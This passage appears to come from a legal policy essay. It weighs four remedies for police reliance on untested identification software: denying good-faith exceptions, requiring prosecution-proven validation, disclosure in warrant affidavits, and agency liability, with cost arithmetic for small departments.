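One proposal would deny the good-faith exception to an agency that relies on its own untested tool. This would extend the reasoning of *Wells*, in which the D.C. court refused to let a supervision agency claim good-faith reliance on its own regulation. The proposal matches the last row of the table, where testing saves the agency the most, but only if courts still excuse honest errors by agencies that did test. Otherwise the agency would still be better off not knowing. The rule would also have to cover warrants. A judge had signed a warrant in 78 per cent of the cases Tokson and Gentithes found in which courts excused the police, and *Leon* would protect most officers who used an untested tool to get one. The Supreme Court could fix that by adding untested tools to *Leon*'s list of situations in which reliance on a warrant is unreasonable.

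A related proposal would require the prosecution to prove that somebody had validated the tool before officers relied on it. Defendants would then not need an audit to show systemic negligence, a burden that worried Justice Ginsburg in *Herring*. The test would have to resemble real use and be repeated after major software updates. Otherwise, courts could excuse errors for years because of one old test.

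Small departments could not afford this alone. Under the last rule in the table, testing saves the department $480 for each of its 1,000 arrests or searches. A town with 20 a year would save:

20 × $480 = $9,600

Saving $9,600 would not pay for a $100,000 test, so the town would either stop using the tool or keep using it untested and hope never to have to defend it. If 11 such towns shared one test, their combined savings of $105,600 would just cover the cost. A state laboratory could run one test for every department in the state, although each department would still have to check how its own detectives used the results.

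Requiring officers to tell the judge about the tool would be much less burdensome. A warrant affidavit could name the software, say how many candidates it returned, and give its error rate or say that nobody had measured it. Of the four proposals, only this one could directly prevent a wrongful arrest, and defendants would also learn what to ask for. California already makes officers disclose AI in police reports, though not in these terms. But judges may not have time to use the information. Tokson and Gentithes cite a 2018 report that Utah judges approved about 98 per cent of electronic warrant applications, often in under ten minutes. If a hurried judge signs anyway, disclosure could strengthen the officer's excuse without improving the tool.

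The last proposal would make the agency liable instead of the officer. Under *Owen*, a city already cannot plead good faith, but victims still have to trace the violation to a policy or custom. Congress or a state legislature could remove that obstacle and make the agency pay whenever officers arrest an innocent person on an unconfirmed match. Liability under this rule, the first row of the table, would not depend on what anybody knew, so the agency would gain nothing by staying ignorant and could safely share its test results. The rule would also help innocent people like Lipps.

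The drawback is that careful agencies would also have to pay damages. The department in the example would still owe $200,000 a year after testing, and it might drop a tool that protected more people than it harmed. A legislature could reduce this problem by capping damages, or by making agencies pay as much for eyewitness errors as for software errors, so that no method seemed less expensive only because the law ignored its mistakes. Michigan already has something close to agency liability, since people falsely accused of fraud because of the software could sue the state itself.
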